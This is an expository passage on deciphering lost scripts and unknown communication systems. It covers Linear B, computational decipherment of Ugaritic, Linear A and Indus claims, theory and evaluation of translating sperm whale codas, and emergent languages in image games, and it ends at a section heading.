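Ventris noticed that Kober's groups appeared on tablets from Knossos but not on those from Pylos, on the Greek mainland, and guessed that they contained Cretan place names. One sign was very common at the start of words, which in a syllabic script suggests a plain vowel, so he tried *a*. Two others resembled the signs for *na* and *ti* in a later script from Cyprus that scholars could already read. The sign in the row of *na* and the column of *ti* then had to be *ni*. One word now read a-?-ni-?, which fitted Amnisos, the harbour of Knossos, if spelled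 a-mi-ni-so. The sign with the consonant of *na* and the vowel of *so* was then *no*, and another word, ?-no-so, looked like Knossos.

As Ventris filled in more values, Greek words began to appear, although he had expected a language related to Etruscan. He announced the result on BBC radio on 1 July 1952. According to Judson's *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B*, he had values for only about two-thirds of the signs at that point, and nearly one-sixth are still uncertain or unknown today. Many of these remain unsettled because so few examples of them survive, even though there is enough text to settle the script as a whole.

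In 1952 there was room to doubt Ventris's reading because he had to assume loose spelling rules. These rules dropped many consonants at the ends of syllables and did not distinguish *l* from *r*, so one written word could match several Greek ones. Someone determined to find Greek could therefore find a lot of it, even if the reading was wrong.

The best answer came the following year from Carl Blegen, who was excavating at Pylos. He tried the values on a tablet Ventris had never seen, which had drawings beside the words. Next to a picture of three-legged cauldrons he read *ti-ri-po-de*, "tripods". Further along were drawings of vessels called *di-pa*, which Homer would call *depas*. A vessel with four handles was labelled *qe-to-ro-we*, one with three *ti-ri-jo-we*, and one with none *a-no-we*. These can be read as "four-eared", "three-eared" and "earless".

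The tablet literally grounded the reading, because its words and drawings described the same objects. The word for the vessel stayed the same while the number of handles changed, so the tablet also separated features that might otherwise have coincided. Ventris could not have adjusted his sound values to fit it.

### Letting a computer guess the key

Computer scientists began with problems closer to ordinary ciphers. Kevin Knight and colleagues used *expectation-maximisation*, a procedure that alternates between guessing the message and improving the key. Their program takes the cipher and a separate body of ordinary text in the presumed language of the message. From the ordinary text, it learns which letters tend to follow which, and uses this as its prior. It also keeps a table of probabilities for how each letter might appear in the cipher, which starts out nearly uninformative.

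In the first step, the program uses the table and the prior to calculate how likely each possible reading of the cipher is. Suppose that, according to the table, "qu" and "tx" fit a pair of symbols equally well, but "qu" is a hundred times more common in the language. The program then assigns "qu" about 99% of the probability for that pair. In the second step, it adds up these probabilities across the whole text and rebuilds the table from the totals, which makes that second symbol more likely to be read as "u" wherever it appears. Repeating the two steps never makes the cipher less probable under the model, but the program can still end up with a mediocre key, so researchers usually run it from many random starting points and keep the best result.

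Luo, Cao and Barzilay wrote in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow* (2019) that no one had yet shown such techniques to work on archaeological material. A cipher maps modern French onto symbols by a fixed rule, but a lost language differs from its living relatives in sounds, grammar and vocabulary, so there may be no key that turns one into the other.

### Ugaritic as a test

In *Lost Languages* (2002), Andrew Robinson wrote that decipherment needs a combination of logic and intuition "that computers do not (and presumably cannot) possess" (quoted in Hardesty, 2010, *Computer automatically deciphers ancient language*). The first serious counterexample was *A Statistical Model for Lost Language Decipherment* (Snyder, Barzilay and Knight, 2010). The paper used Ugaritic, a Semitic language from ancient Syria with a 30-letter alphabet. Scholars had read Ugaritic since the 1930s, so the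 results could be checked against the known decipherment.

The program received Ugaritic text and text in Hebrew, a related language, but the texts were not translations of each other. It looked for *cognates*, words in the two languages that descend from the same older word. Its statistical model handled letters and word parts together, because a good guess about a letter should make more prefixes, stems and endings match Hebrew ones, and a good match between endings is evidence about letters. The program mapped 29 of the 30 letters correctly and found the right Hebrew cognate for 60% of the Ugaritic words that had one.

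It had considerable help with Hebrew. According to Luo and colleagues, the researchers gave it a list of Hebrew word parts and showed it how every Hebrew word divided into them. This help included no paired examples, but it depended on knowing Hebrew grammar and having chosen the right language.

Luo and colleagues wanted a method that needed less tailoring. It still took a vocabulary from the lost language and one from a known relative, and relied on four regularities in how languages change:

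- Matching characters occur in similar surroundings.
- Cognates rarely change the order of their sounds.
- A word usually has only one cognate in the other language.
- Related languages share a substantial number of cognates.

A character-level neural network takes a lost word and gives probabilities for how its relative might be spelled. The lower the expected *edit distance* between these spellings and a known word, the better the match. Edit distance is the number of letters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one spelling into the other.

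The program then has to choose a good set of matches overall. Suppose that lost word A is at distance 1 from known word P and 2 from Q, while B is at distance 1 from P and 4 from Q. Both lost words are closest to P, but only one can be matched with it. Matching A with P and B with Q gives a total distance of 5, while matching A with Q and B with P gives 3. *Minimum-cost flow* is a standard way to solve this problem for thousands of words. It treats each match as one unit of flow from a lost word to a known word, allows each lost word at most one match, and finds the set with the smallest total distance for a required number of matches. Some words can stay unmatched, which matters because many have no cognate.

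The network then trains on the new matches and recalculates the costs, and the program matches again. To keep early mistakes from becoming permanent, each round blends the new matches with the old ones and restarts the network from scratch.

| Test | Earlier best | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ugaritic, every word has a cognate | 90.4% | 93.5% |
| Ugaritic, with unmatched words on both sides | 60.4% | 65.9% |
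| Linear B, every word has a Greek partner | none | 84.7% |
| Linear B, with only Greek names on the known side | none | 67.3% |

The figures give the share of cognates the program matched correctly. The Ugaritic result with unmatched words is the most realistic. For Linear B, the researchers took 919 pairs from a modern lexicon of the script, separated the two columns and had the program match them again. In the last test, they kept all the Linear B words but only 455 Greek proper names, to imitate Ventris's use of place names. Every Greek word in both tests therefore had a Linear B partner, and the lexicon existed only because people had already deciphered the script. The program was solving a much tidier problem than Ventris did, so the 84.7% result is little guide to how it would do on a new script.

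The method depended on these regularities. On the realistic Ugaritic test, accuracy fell to zero when the researchers removed either the penalty for changing the order of characters or the direct connection from each input character to the output, which kept the network focused on local correspondences. Without the flow step, accuracy was 8.6%. Methods that align whole clouds of word vectors are more flexible, but they need far more text than ancient scripts usually provide.

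A correct cognate can still be a misleading translation. The Linear B word *qa-si-re-u* is an early form of the Greek *basileus*, "king", but on the tablets it refers to a local official. A program can correctly match the two words by sound, but only the context in the tablets can show that the meaning changed.

### Linear A: readable sounds, unknown language

Linear A, used in Crete from about 1800 to 1450 BC, is the script from which Linear B developed. The two share some 60 syllable signs, so scholars can tentatively pronounce much of Linear A. Decipherment is hard because the resulting words don't clearly belong to any known language, and the surviving texts are fewer than those in Linear B and often just inventories. *Writing in Bronze Age Crete* (Salgarella, 2025) and *The Wor(l)ds of Linear A* (Salgarella and Petrakis, 2026) both describe the script as undeciphered.

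However, AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), written by an acquaintance of Tom Di Mino, reports that he used Claude Code to search the texts and concluded that the language was Semitic. He proposes values for 40 signs and English translations for 408 terms. His central step is to read \*301, a sign of unknown sound, as *na* in *a-ta-i-\*301-wa-ja*, a word from a prayer formula. This produces *nawaya*, which he connects with a Semitic root meaning "to dwell".

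Experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the work in June. One match of this kind is weak evidence, because Di Mino could choose the sound of the unknown sign, and a word matching three consonants is easy to find in a Semitic dictionary. The same inscription also has a different sign for *na* in three other words. Scripts sometimes have two signs for similar syllables, but the second sign here would need an explanation.

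*3,800-Year-Old Phaistos Disk's Script May Have Been Designed to Conceal Sacred Texts* (Altuntaş, 2026) still described Linear A as undeciphered in early December 2026. It describes an experiment by Brent Davis on the Phaistos Disk, a clay disk from Crete with 241 stamped impressions of 45 signs. Fifteen of the signs look like Linear A signs. Davis chose sounds for the other 30 so that neighbouring signs would form combinations found in 904 Linear A words, and 108 of the 115 combinations matched. He stresses that he set out to maximise the match and has not deciphered the disk. The 94% match rate partly reflects his freedom to choose 30 values. His 2018 comparison of sign patterns, which involved no such choice, is better evidence that the disk and Linear A record related languages.

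### How to read a language that isn't there

The danger of flexible keys is clearest in work on the Indus script, from the Bronze Age cities of what is now Pakistan and northwest India. The inscriptions typically have about five signs, no bilingual text is known, and some scholars doubt that the signs record speech. Raghavendra (2026), in *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment*, tested how easily one could "read" such a corpus if it contained no language. He generated 3,000 short inscriptions in which signs stood for things like gods, offices and goods, but never for sounds or words. A program then searched for a key that would turn the inscriptions into strings of dictionary words by giving each sign a letter. Several signs could share the same letter.

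| Dictionary | Texts readable, key fitted to all | Texts readable, key not fitted to them | Random keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.0% | 74.2% | 6.5% |
| Sanskrit | 88.1% | 61.0% | 5.8% |
| Tamil | 67.7% | 44.1% | 9.5% |

By Shannon's formula, about 615 letters of English should be enough to fix the key, since giving one of 26 letters to each of the 419 signs in use takes about 1,970 bits. The corpus has 13,717 signs, but the program tested only whether a text could be divided into words, and a string of unrelated short words passes that test. It therefore used only a fraction of the redundancy that the formula assumes, and texts of four or five signs offer little context anyway.

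Testing a key on new inscriptions is of limited help. The English key still produced readings for 74% of them, presumably because the inscriptions follow common formulas. Comparing keys fitted to different resamplings of the corpus was more revealing. When Raghavendra fitted six keys this way, allowing looser Sanskrit spelling and grammar, each produced readings for over 93% of the corpus, but they agreed on only 9.3% of sign values.

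A claimed decipherment of the real script met a similar objection in November 2026. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) describes how the data scientist Siva Raj and a collaborator had Claude guess what the signs depict, turn the pictures into words in Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, and look for names that fitted the seals. Tamil did best, and did worse when they scrambled the signs. But scrambling tests only whether the order of the signs matters, and order also matters in Raghavendra's corpus. The critic Harsha Garlapati found that the same code could also "read" the same seal in Japanese.

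Rare signs would remain a problem even if the language were known. *Rerouting Connection* (2025) reports that 113 of 419 Indus signs occur only once. Many seals carry a picture, but the same one-horned animal appears with many different inscriptions, so it can't confirm readings of these signs the way drawings of tripods did for Linear B.

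## Whale communication: what can be proved when the two sides have different subjects

Anyone deciphering Linear B could guess that its tablets named towns and listed goods, because people in many places have kept such records, but nobody can make a similar guess about what sperm whales communicate. The whales exchange short rhythmic sequences of clicks called codas, which Project CETI, a nonprofit with a research site in Dominica, aims to translate. English text covers subjects that whales don't communicate about, such as smartphones, so a translator that tries to make their codas resemble ordinary English text will go wrong. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) worked out what one can still prove despite such a large domain gap.

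### The mermaid and the prior

A theory of translation error needs a definition of the correct translation. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a mermaid who is fluent in both English and whale. Her translations define the *ideal translator*, f★, and the error of any other translator f is the share of whale texts that it translates differently from her:

err(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ f★(x) ]

Here x is a text drawn at random from the whales' communication. The mermaid is an answer key that exists only in principle.

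The method chooses from a *family of translators*, Θ, which contains every candidate it is willing to consider. It also has a set of recorded texts x₁, …, xₘ and a prior ρ, where ρ(y) is the plausibility of the English text y as a translation of something a whale communicated. It then picks the translator whose outputs are most plausible overall:

θ̂ = the θ in Θ that minimises Σ log( 1 / ρ(f_θ(xᵢ)) )

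This is maximum-likelihood estimation, which multiplies the plausibilities of each candidate's translations and chooses the candidate with the highest product. Every candidate must be one-to-one, meaning it never gives two whale texts the same translation. Otherwise, the highest-scoring candidate might translate every text as "Hello".

A language model can serve as the prior if a prompt specifies who is speaking. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" about 13 times the probability of "I just ate a giant squid". When the text began with "A sperm whale said:", the squid sentence became more than 5,000 times more likely than the cheeseburger sentence.

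This rule requires only that each translation be plausible under the prior, so translations of whale communication can cover a small part of English. Methods that match two clouds of points require the translations, taken together, to resemble the whole target language.

The hope is that a wrong translator will eventually contradict itself or the facts. In one example, a whale mentions coming back from "the reef", and a second paragraph says there were many sea turtles at the reef. If the first paragraph instead says "the ocean basin", it is just as plausible on its own, but the two paragraphs together become about 10,000 times less likely under GPT-3. Writing "basin" in both places still leaves the text about 1,000 times less likely than the correct version, presumably because GPT-3 has learned that turtles don't gather in the deep ocean.

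### Sharks, salmon and a knowledge graph

Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for two simplified models of language. In the first, every sentence states a relation between two things, such as one animal eating another. These facts form a *knowledge graph*, with a node for each animal and an arrow from each animal to those it eats.

Their illustration uses three Welsh sentences and four English ones:

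- bwytaodd siarc siarc; bwytaodd eog bennog; bwytaodd siarc eog
- sharks eat salmon; salmon eat herring; sharks eat sharks; herring eat mysidacea (small crustaceans)

"Bwytaodd" appears in every Welsh sentence and "eat" in every English one, so they probably match. "Siarc" occurs twice in one sentence, and "sharks" is the only English word that does the same. "Eog" is the only other animal that appears with "siarc", so it should be "salmon", which leaves "herring" for "bennog". Of the 24 ways to assign three of the four English animals to the Welsh words, only this one turns every Welsh sentence into an English sentence on the list.

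The sentence "bwytaodd siarc siarc" ("a shark ate a shark") is needed to settle the translation. Without it, the Welsh sentences describe a food chain of three animals, and the English sentences contain two such chains (shark, salmon, herring) and (salmon, herring, mysidacea). Both translations fit perfectly, and hearing the remaining two Welsh sentences another thousand times would not help to choose between them.

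The general model generates both graphs at random. The English graph has n nodes, and each possible arrow is present with probability p. The whale graph covers r of these nodes, but the translator doesn't know which ones. For each possible arrow between those r nodes, the whale graph copies the English graph with probability α and otherwise includes the arrow independently with probability p. When α = 1, the whales and the prior agree on every fact within the whales' subject, and when α = 0, they agree only by chance.

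A candidate translator assigns each whale word a different English word and translates sentences word by word. There are n!/(n − r)! such translators. This is a huge number, but far smaller than the number of ways to match whole sentences with whole sentences. With at least 99% probability, the chosen translator's error is at most

O( log n / (α²d) + (1/α) · √(r log n / m) )

The O hides constant factors, and the other symbols mean:

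- n, the number of words in the target language
- r, the number of words in the source language
- d, the average number of relations per word, a rough measure of the language's complexity
- α, the agreement between the two graphs, or the amount of common ground
- m, the number of source sentences recorded

The second term arises because the recordings are limited, and quadrupling the number of recordings halves it. The quantity r log n is roughly the logarithm of the number of candidates.

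The simplified theorem describes d as the average degree of the English graph, but the formal version uses p·r instead, the number of relations per word within the whales' own subject. The difference matters if whales talk about only a small part of what English covers. If English has 1,000 words with 50 relations each, and whales have words for 100 of those things, only about five of each word's relations stay inside the whale graph, so the formal theorem uses about five where the simplified one uses 50.

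### Why unlimited recordings leave some errors

The first term doesn't contain m, so it remains even when the translator has heard every sentence the whales ever use. Suppose p and α are both ½. A correct translation of a whale sentence then has a 75% chance of being in the English graph, while an incorrect one has a 50% chance. If a whale word appears in only four different sentences, the right English word should make about three of them plausible, but any given wrong word has a 31% chance of doing at least as well. With many wrong words, some probably will. If the word appears in 100 different sentences, the right translation should make about 75 plausible, and a given wrong word has less than one chance in a million of matching that.

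The right word's advantage grows in proportion to α times the number of sentences, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. The right word therefore needs about 1/α² sentences to stand out, which explains the α²d in the formula. The log n appears because the more wrong candidates there are, the more likely one is to match well by chance. The formula also implies that a language with four times as many relations per word can be translated with half as much agreement. The paper's most surprising conclusion is that a more complex language should be *easier* to translate without pairs, given enough recordings.

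Goldwasser and colleagues checked these trends on small random graphs with 10 English words, averaging about five relations each, and 9 source words. They tested agreement levels of 0, 0.33, 0.66 and 1, and repeated each experiment 20 times. A program tried all 3.6 million translators. The best one's error fell with more sentences and higher agreement. In a separate experiment with agreement fixed at 0.5, error was lower for source languages with more words.

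These experiments support the direction of each effect, but they don't test the guarantee. For 9 source words, 10 target words and near-perfect agreement, the theorem gives an upper bound on the error of about 171, which is uninformative because no error can exceed 1. With p and α at ½ and unlimited recordings, the theorem guarantees an error below 10% only when each language has at least about 255,000 words. The constants are probably very loose, so the theorem is better evidence about how the error changes than about how large it will be.

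### Common nonsense

In the knowledge graph model, whale messages are made of parts that combine. The second model treats each text as an indivisible item. It relies on the idea that some texts, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", are nonsense for everyone, including whales. A good prior would give such texts almost no probability.

The model starts with a set P of plausible English texts and a smaller subset T, the mermaid's translations of whale texts. It then removes each text from both sets with probability α, which now measures the amount of shared nonsense. All remaining texts are equally common, so the translator can't use frequencies and can only reject a candidate for producing nonsense.

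The bound follows from a short calculation. Suppose a candidate translates a fraction e of texts wrongly. Each wrong translation has a probability of about α of being nonsense, so a random recording exposes the candidate with probability αe. The chance that it survives m recordings is about e^(−αem), using the ordinary constant e = 2.718… as the base. If there are |Θ| candidates, we can expect all the ones this bad to fail once |Θ| times that chance is below 1, which happens when the error exceeds ln|Θ|/(αm). The same counting of surviving keys gave Shannon's unicity distance. The full result is

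err(θ̂) = O( ln|Θ| / (α · min(m, |T|)) )

The |T| appears because the whales have only so many different texts. Once the translator has heard them all, repeats provide no new tests.

For example, suppose a translator has to match 1,000 whale signals with 1,000 English words, so |Θ| = 1000! and ln|Θ| ≈ 5,912. If α = 0.1, reducing the error to 10% takes about 5,912 / (0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 590,000 recorded texts, ignoring constants. If the whales have only 100,000 different texts, the error bound never falls below 59%, no matter how many recordings we collect. With the constants in the formal theorem, the requirement rises to about 3.6 million recordings, and the language must have at least 57 million texts.

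With paired examples, the standard bound is ln|Θ|/m, again ignoring constants. Learning without pairs therefore takes 1/α times as much data, or ten times as much in this example. That increase seems modest, and Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a translator can be much simpler than a language model. It doesn't need to encode the fact that calves nurse from their mothers, because the prior already does. They also prove that for some families of translators no method can beat the bound by more than a constant factor.

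The experiment for this model used 100,000 source texts, a million target texts and 100,000 candidate translators, one of which was correct. More nonsense among the target texts and more recordings both reduced the average error of the surviving candidates. But this was an easy test, because the wrong candidates were random matchings, so they were wrong about almost every text. When half of the target texts are nonsense, 17 recordings should be enough to eliminate nearly all the wrong candidates. A real family of translators would also include some that are wrong about only a few words, and these are much harder to eliminate.

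### Where the assumptions are weakest

Both models rely on randomness to break symmetry. Large random graphs almost never look the same after relabelling, and random nonsense is equally likely to expose any mistake. Symmetries can remain in real languages, and Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a translator that swaps "left" and "right" everywhere. Very few of its translations would be implausible, so any number of recordings might fail to rule it out. They call such a translator a *plausible ambiguity*, and some of these can be resolved only with supervision, meaning paired examples or something similar. They prove in general only that, with enough data, the chosen translator is no worse than the worst plausible ambiguity. The two models have better bounds because ambiguities that cause large errors are rare in them.

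The one-to-one assumption conflicts with the paper's own example of feature mismatch. Sperm whales use echolocation, perceiving objects by the echoes of their clicks. They may communicate about what they perceive this way, and English has no words for much of it. The mermaid might have to write "(something about echolocation)". If she writes this for two different messages, the ideal translator is no longer one-to-one and the theorems don't apply. She might do better, since people born blind understand verbs about vision as accurately as sighted people do. But understanding a verb is much easier than telling apart hundreds of echoes that no person has heard as a whale does.

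Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a version that allows some loss. It scores each translation by its plausibility and by how well a second model can recover the original whale text from it, with a parameter λ setting the balance between the two. A very small λ requires perfect recovery, while a very large one again favors the translator that always outputs "Hello". They prove nothing about the values in between. The recovery test also checks only the round trip, so a translator that swaps meanings consistently would pass it.

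The theorems also assume that the ideal translator belongs to the family Θ. A family of word-by-word translators would exclude it if the meaning of a coda depended on its tempo or on the codas before it. A larger family is more likely to include the ideal translator, but it also increases ln|Θ|. If the family contains every possible translator, the bounds guarantee nothing.

The prior may be the hardest part to get right, because it has to give a reasonable probability to true statements about a life that no person has lived. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine that whales might measure time in naps. An ordinary language model would give "I just dove for 6 naps" a low probability, so they suggest that a translator could write a background note explaining the custom and place it before every translation. This might work once someone has discovered the custom. Until then, a prior built from human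 writing will favour translations in which whales talk about what people already believe matters to whales, and it will be most likely to reject the most interesting discoveries.

Finally, the bounds ignore computing time. Trying every translator is feasible with 10 words but not with 1,000. Goldwasser and colleagues cite evaluations in which translators trained without pairs did worse than those trained with pairs, despite having several orders of magnitude more data. Their theory suggests that the data often contain the information needed to translate, so better search methods might close much of this gap, but they leave finding such methods to later work.

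### When one mind's concepts must exist in another's

The mermaid's difficulty with echolocation raises the more basic question of when we can be sure that another mind has a given concept at all. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from Quine's observation that two models can make the same predictions with very different internal structures, then look for concepts that must be present in both.

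They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who explain their observations with *latent variables*, quantities that they infer instead of observing directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be observations of two parts of the world, and let Λ be an agent's latent variable. Two conditions apply to both agents:

- *Agreement on observables*: Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
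- *Mediation*: each agent's latent accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. For an agent who knows Λ, learning X₁ reveals nothing more about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Alice's latent is *natural* if it also satisfies a third condition, *redundancy*, which means that she could work out its value from either X₁ or X₂ alone. By the theorem, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's (that is, its value can be calculated from the value of his), whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

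Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two photographs of one ball that have only the ball's colour in common. Everything else in each photograph, such as scratches on the print, is independent of the other photograph. Colour is a natural latent because either photograph reveals it and it explains why they match. Bob may never think about colour as such, but his latent has to explain the match, so it must contain the colour in some form. If Alice's latent also records the scratches on the first print, Bob's latent is no longer guaranteed to contain everything in hers, because he can explain the match without the scratches.

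The proof in the other direction uses the fact that Bob can choose either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. He can choose X₁ because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by seeing X₁ again, and the same argument applies to X₂. If Alice's latent has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to calculate it from either observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

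The result still holds approximately when the conditions are slightly violated. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. One person describes the coin by its exact bias, and another only by whether a batch came up mostly heads or mostly tails. The two batches nearly always have the same majority unless the coin is close to fair, and on average the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the exact bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, out of a possible one bit. The translation works in only one direction, because the majority doesn't determine the exact bias.

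For whales, this suggests looking for concepts that show up repeatedly in what both species can observe. If a whale and a biologist make the same predictions about where a squid will be, and each of several observations reveals its position, then any whale concept that explains how those observations fit together must contain the position. The theorem doesn't cover the fine detail of an echo that people don't observe, because the two species share no predictions about it. It also doesn't show how to find the function that converts one concept into the other, or which coda refers to the concept, if any does. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

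### Scoring a translator without an answer key

Even a perfect whale translator would be hard to recognise. Goldwasser and colleagues raise the possibility that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. Fluent output therefore doesn't show that a translation is correct, especially now that language models can produce fluent but made-up translations.

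*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a test called ShufflEval. The translator handles a conversation one turn at a time, without seeing the other turns. A language model then compares the translated turns in their original order with the same turns shuffled, and picks the version that makes more sense. The score is the share of comparisons in which it picks the original. A translator that makes up each turn independently should score about 0.5, because nothing connects one invented turn to the next. The test uses no observations of the animals' surroundings, but it relies on time as shared grounding, since questions come before answers in both languages.

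Paradise and colleagues tested the method on human languages for which they had reference translations. Fifteen OpenAI models translated the first six paragraphs of 100 Wikipedia articles in ten languages with little data, including Santali and Tulu. For each translated article, the judge compared the original order with ten shuffles, twice each, to cancel out any preference for the version shown first. They repeated the experiment with ten languages that GPT-5 invented to be unlike human ones.

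| Correlation between ShufflEval and reference-based scores | Wikipedia | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged for each translator | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Averaged for each language | 0.86 | 0.94 |

For single Wikipedia articles, the correlation was only 0.54, so the score is much better at ranking translators than at checking one translation. Some of the noise came from the references, since Wikipedia articles in different languages aren't exact translations of each other.

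ShufflEval can give a good translator a low score or a poor one a high score. If cows only repeated "I'm here. Where are you?", even a perfect translator would score near 0.5, because shuffling their conversation changes almost nothing. And if every turn began with a number higher than the last, a translator that understood only the numbers could get a perfect score. Paradise and colleagues note that anyone reading the output would notice this. A translator that consistently swapped "left" and "right" would be harder to catch. Its output would be as coherent as the correct translation and would lose coherence in the same way when shuffled, so ShufflEval can't detect ambiguity caused by symmetry.

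The translators in the experiments also had advantages that a whale translator won't have. For the invented languages, the prompt included a full definition of the language and its culture. The results show that ShufflEval can rank translators that have real information about a language, but not how it would rank translators trained to score well on it. Such training would favour any coherent story the translator could make fit.

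Biologists often test an interpretation by playing sounds back to animals. Paradise and colleagues want to avoid this where possible because it can do harm. In one study, male sperm whales broke off foraging and resting dives when they heard killer whale calls. They also argue that recordings are better value at this stage. If a recording costs 1/2,400 as much as a playback experiment, then spending a quarter of the experimental budget on recordings instead should produce a translator whose loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most about 0.05 higher than if the full budget went on experiments. This assumes that each experiment reveals at most one bit of information about the right translator. The loss also measures how implausible the translations are, not how far they are from the correct ones. Paradise and colleagues accept that experiments may be particularly useful for fine distinctions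 and for situations that recordings don't cover. Experiments could also separate features that coincide.

### No whale translation yet

As of late 2026, nobody has translated sperm whale communication. Paradise and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that "even rough translation is beyond our reach", and later reports describe no breakthrough. IFLScience's *Want To Talk To Animals?* (2026), based on a September interview with Gruber, still asks whether people could truly communicate with another species.

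Researchers have learned more about the form of codas than about their meaning. National Geographic's *When ships are nearby, sperm whales change their calls* (2026) reports that some codas contain elements that function like vowels. Maier's *Listening to the Deep* (2026) reports that biologists have catalogued about 22 types of coda, and that the two most common make up about two-thirds of recordings. It also describes a study in which Beguš, Leban and Gero trained a model to generate realistic codas and then examined which acoustic features the model relied on. This method can suggest features to investigate, but a feature that matters for producing a realistic sound might not mean anything to a whale.

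The theory gives grounds for optimism only about complex languages, so the coda counts matter. If two types make up two-thirds of recordings and 20 others share the rest, the type of a coda carries at most about 3 bits of information. Whales would have to combine codas in long sequences, or vary their rhythm and vowel, to reach the complexity that the theorems require. They may well do so, but a catalogue of coda types can't show whether they do.

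Records of what whales are doing when they make a sound may help sooner. Goldwasser and colleagues describe Project CETI's underwater microphones, which cover 20 by 20 kilometres, along with its drones and the tags that whales carry. Such data could bring the problem closer to the driving game, in which researchers knew the situation behind each message. For example, Bassi (2026) reports in *Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near* that several whales in the eastern Caribbean left shorter gaps between clicks and used one coda pattern more than another when vessels were near. The pattern might refer to ships, express alarm or be easier to hear over an engine. Recordings made near other sources of noise, or near quiet boats, would help separate these explanations.

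## Languages invented in image games: fluent translations and low-level features

Nobody can check a translation of a whale's coda yet, so researchers also practise on invented languages whose subject they know. They train two artificial agents to communicate about photographs, then try to translate the messages without knowing which photograph each message describes. They check the translations against captions that people wrote for the same photographs.

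The agents usually play a *referential game*, a descendant of the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender sees a target image and sends a message. A receiver sees the message and several images, and has to pick the target. The other images are called *distractors*. As in the driving game, the agents develop their own code through training. Researchers call this *emergent communication*. The colour and bird games of Andreas and colleagues were also referential games, but those agents sent vectors, while the agents in this section mostly send discrete symbols, which look more like words.

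### Translating through pictures

An early experiment used the game to translate between human languages. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Translation in Multi-Agent Communication*, split a collection of captioned photographs in two. They kept only the English captions for one half and only the Japanese captions for the other, so no photograph had captions in both languages. An English agent and a Japanese agent then learned three things together:

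1. The English agent describes a photograph from the English half. Training pushes its description towards the human caption and towards whatever helps the other agent choose.
2. The Japanese agent turns the English description into a vector, does the same for two photographs, and picks the photograph with the closer vector.
3. The Japanese agent also learns to describe photographs from the Japanese half in Japanese, starting from the same kind of vector.

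After training, the Japanese agent should convert an English sentence and a photograph of the scene it describes into similar vectors. To translate, the agent converts the sentence into a vector and describes that vector in Japanese, as though it came from a photograph. The agents also swap roles during the game, so the English agent learns to translate from Japanese.

The table gives BLEU scores for this method and three others. For "Similar photographs", the researchers matched each photograph with the most similar one in the other half, treated the two captions as translations, and trained an ordinary translator on these makeshift pairs.

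| Test | Similar photographs | Best rival without communication | Lee and colleagues | Trained on real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Japanese | 32.2 | 33.1 | 35.3 | 38.6 |
| Japanese to English | 22.4 | 23.6 | 24.6 | 28.4 |
| English to German, separate captions | 6.8 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 20.0 |
| German to English, separate captions | 14.8 | 18.5 | 19.8 | 21.4 |
| English to German, professional translations | 3.1 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 17.2 |
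| German to English, professional translations | 3.4 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 16.7 |

For English and Japanese, with about 110,000 training photographs, the method scored within four points of a translator trained on real pairs. That translator lacked attention, a mechanism that gives a network direct access to each source word, so a better translator would have widened the gap. With 29,000 photographs and professional translations as the test, the gap was 9 to 11 points.

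Communication improved on the best rival's score by only about one or two points. The best English and Japanese scores also came from agents that could already write captions and whose messages stayed fixed during the game, so only the part that read the foreign language was still learning. Most of the credit should therefore go to the pictures. Both agents received them through a vision network that had already learned to recognise objects, which made a dog in one half of the data look similar to a dog in the other. Lee and colleagues found that translation failed without a common visual space, and that abstract sentences remained difficult even with one.

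They also tested single words, using image search results for 500 concepts in six languages. The agents' first choice was correct for 56.4% of words, compared with 53.0% for the best method that only compared the images. *Learning to translate by learning to communicate* (2022) added an image game to the training of a large multilingual model and improved on a standard system for translating without paired examples.

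### A language with no human speakers

In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, neither agent started with a language, whereas Lee's agents had human captions to imitate. Each of the sender's messages consisted of six symbols from a set of 64, followed by an end marker, which allows 64⁶, or about 69 billion, different messages. The photographs came from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Each image has five captions and labels for the objects in it. The labels come from 80 categories, such as "giraffe", grouped into 12 supercategories, such as "animal".

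The receiver had to find the target among ten images. The researchers trained agents on four versions of the game, which differed only in the nine distractors. For a target showing a giraffe, these were:

- **Random:** any photographs in the collection, such as a fire hydrant.
- **Category:** other photographs containing a giraffe.
- **Supercategory:** photographs of animals, such as a cow in a field.
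- **Inter-category:** photographs from nine different categories, none of them "giraffe". Most photographs contain several objects, so a distractor chosen for its zebra might still have a giraffe in it.

The translator received all the messages from one version of the game and a separate set of English captions. The captions described photographs from the same collection but were not paired with the messages. In the warehouse example, this is like having the machine's records and the people's records for one crate, with both sets shuffled. There is almost no domain gap, so the task is far easier than translating whale communication. Goldwasser and Paradise, who worked on the theory of whale translation, also co-wrote this paper, which presents success with invented languages as a reason to try translating animal communication.

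### Denoising and back-translation

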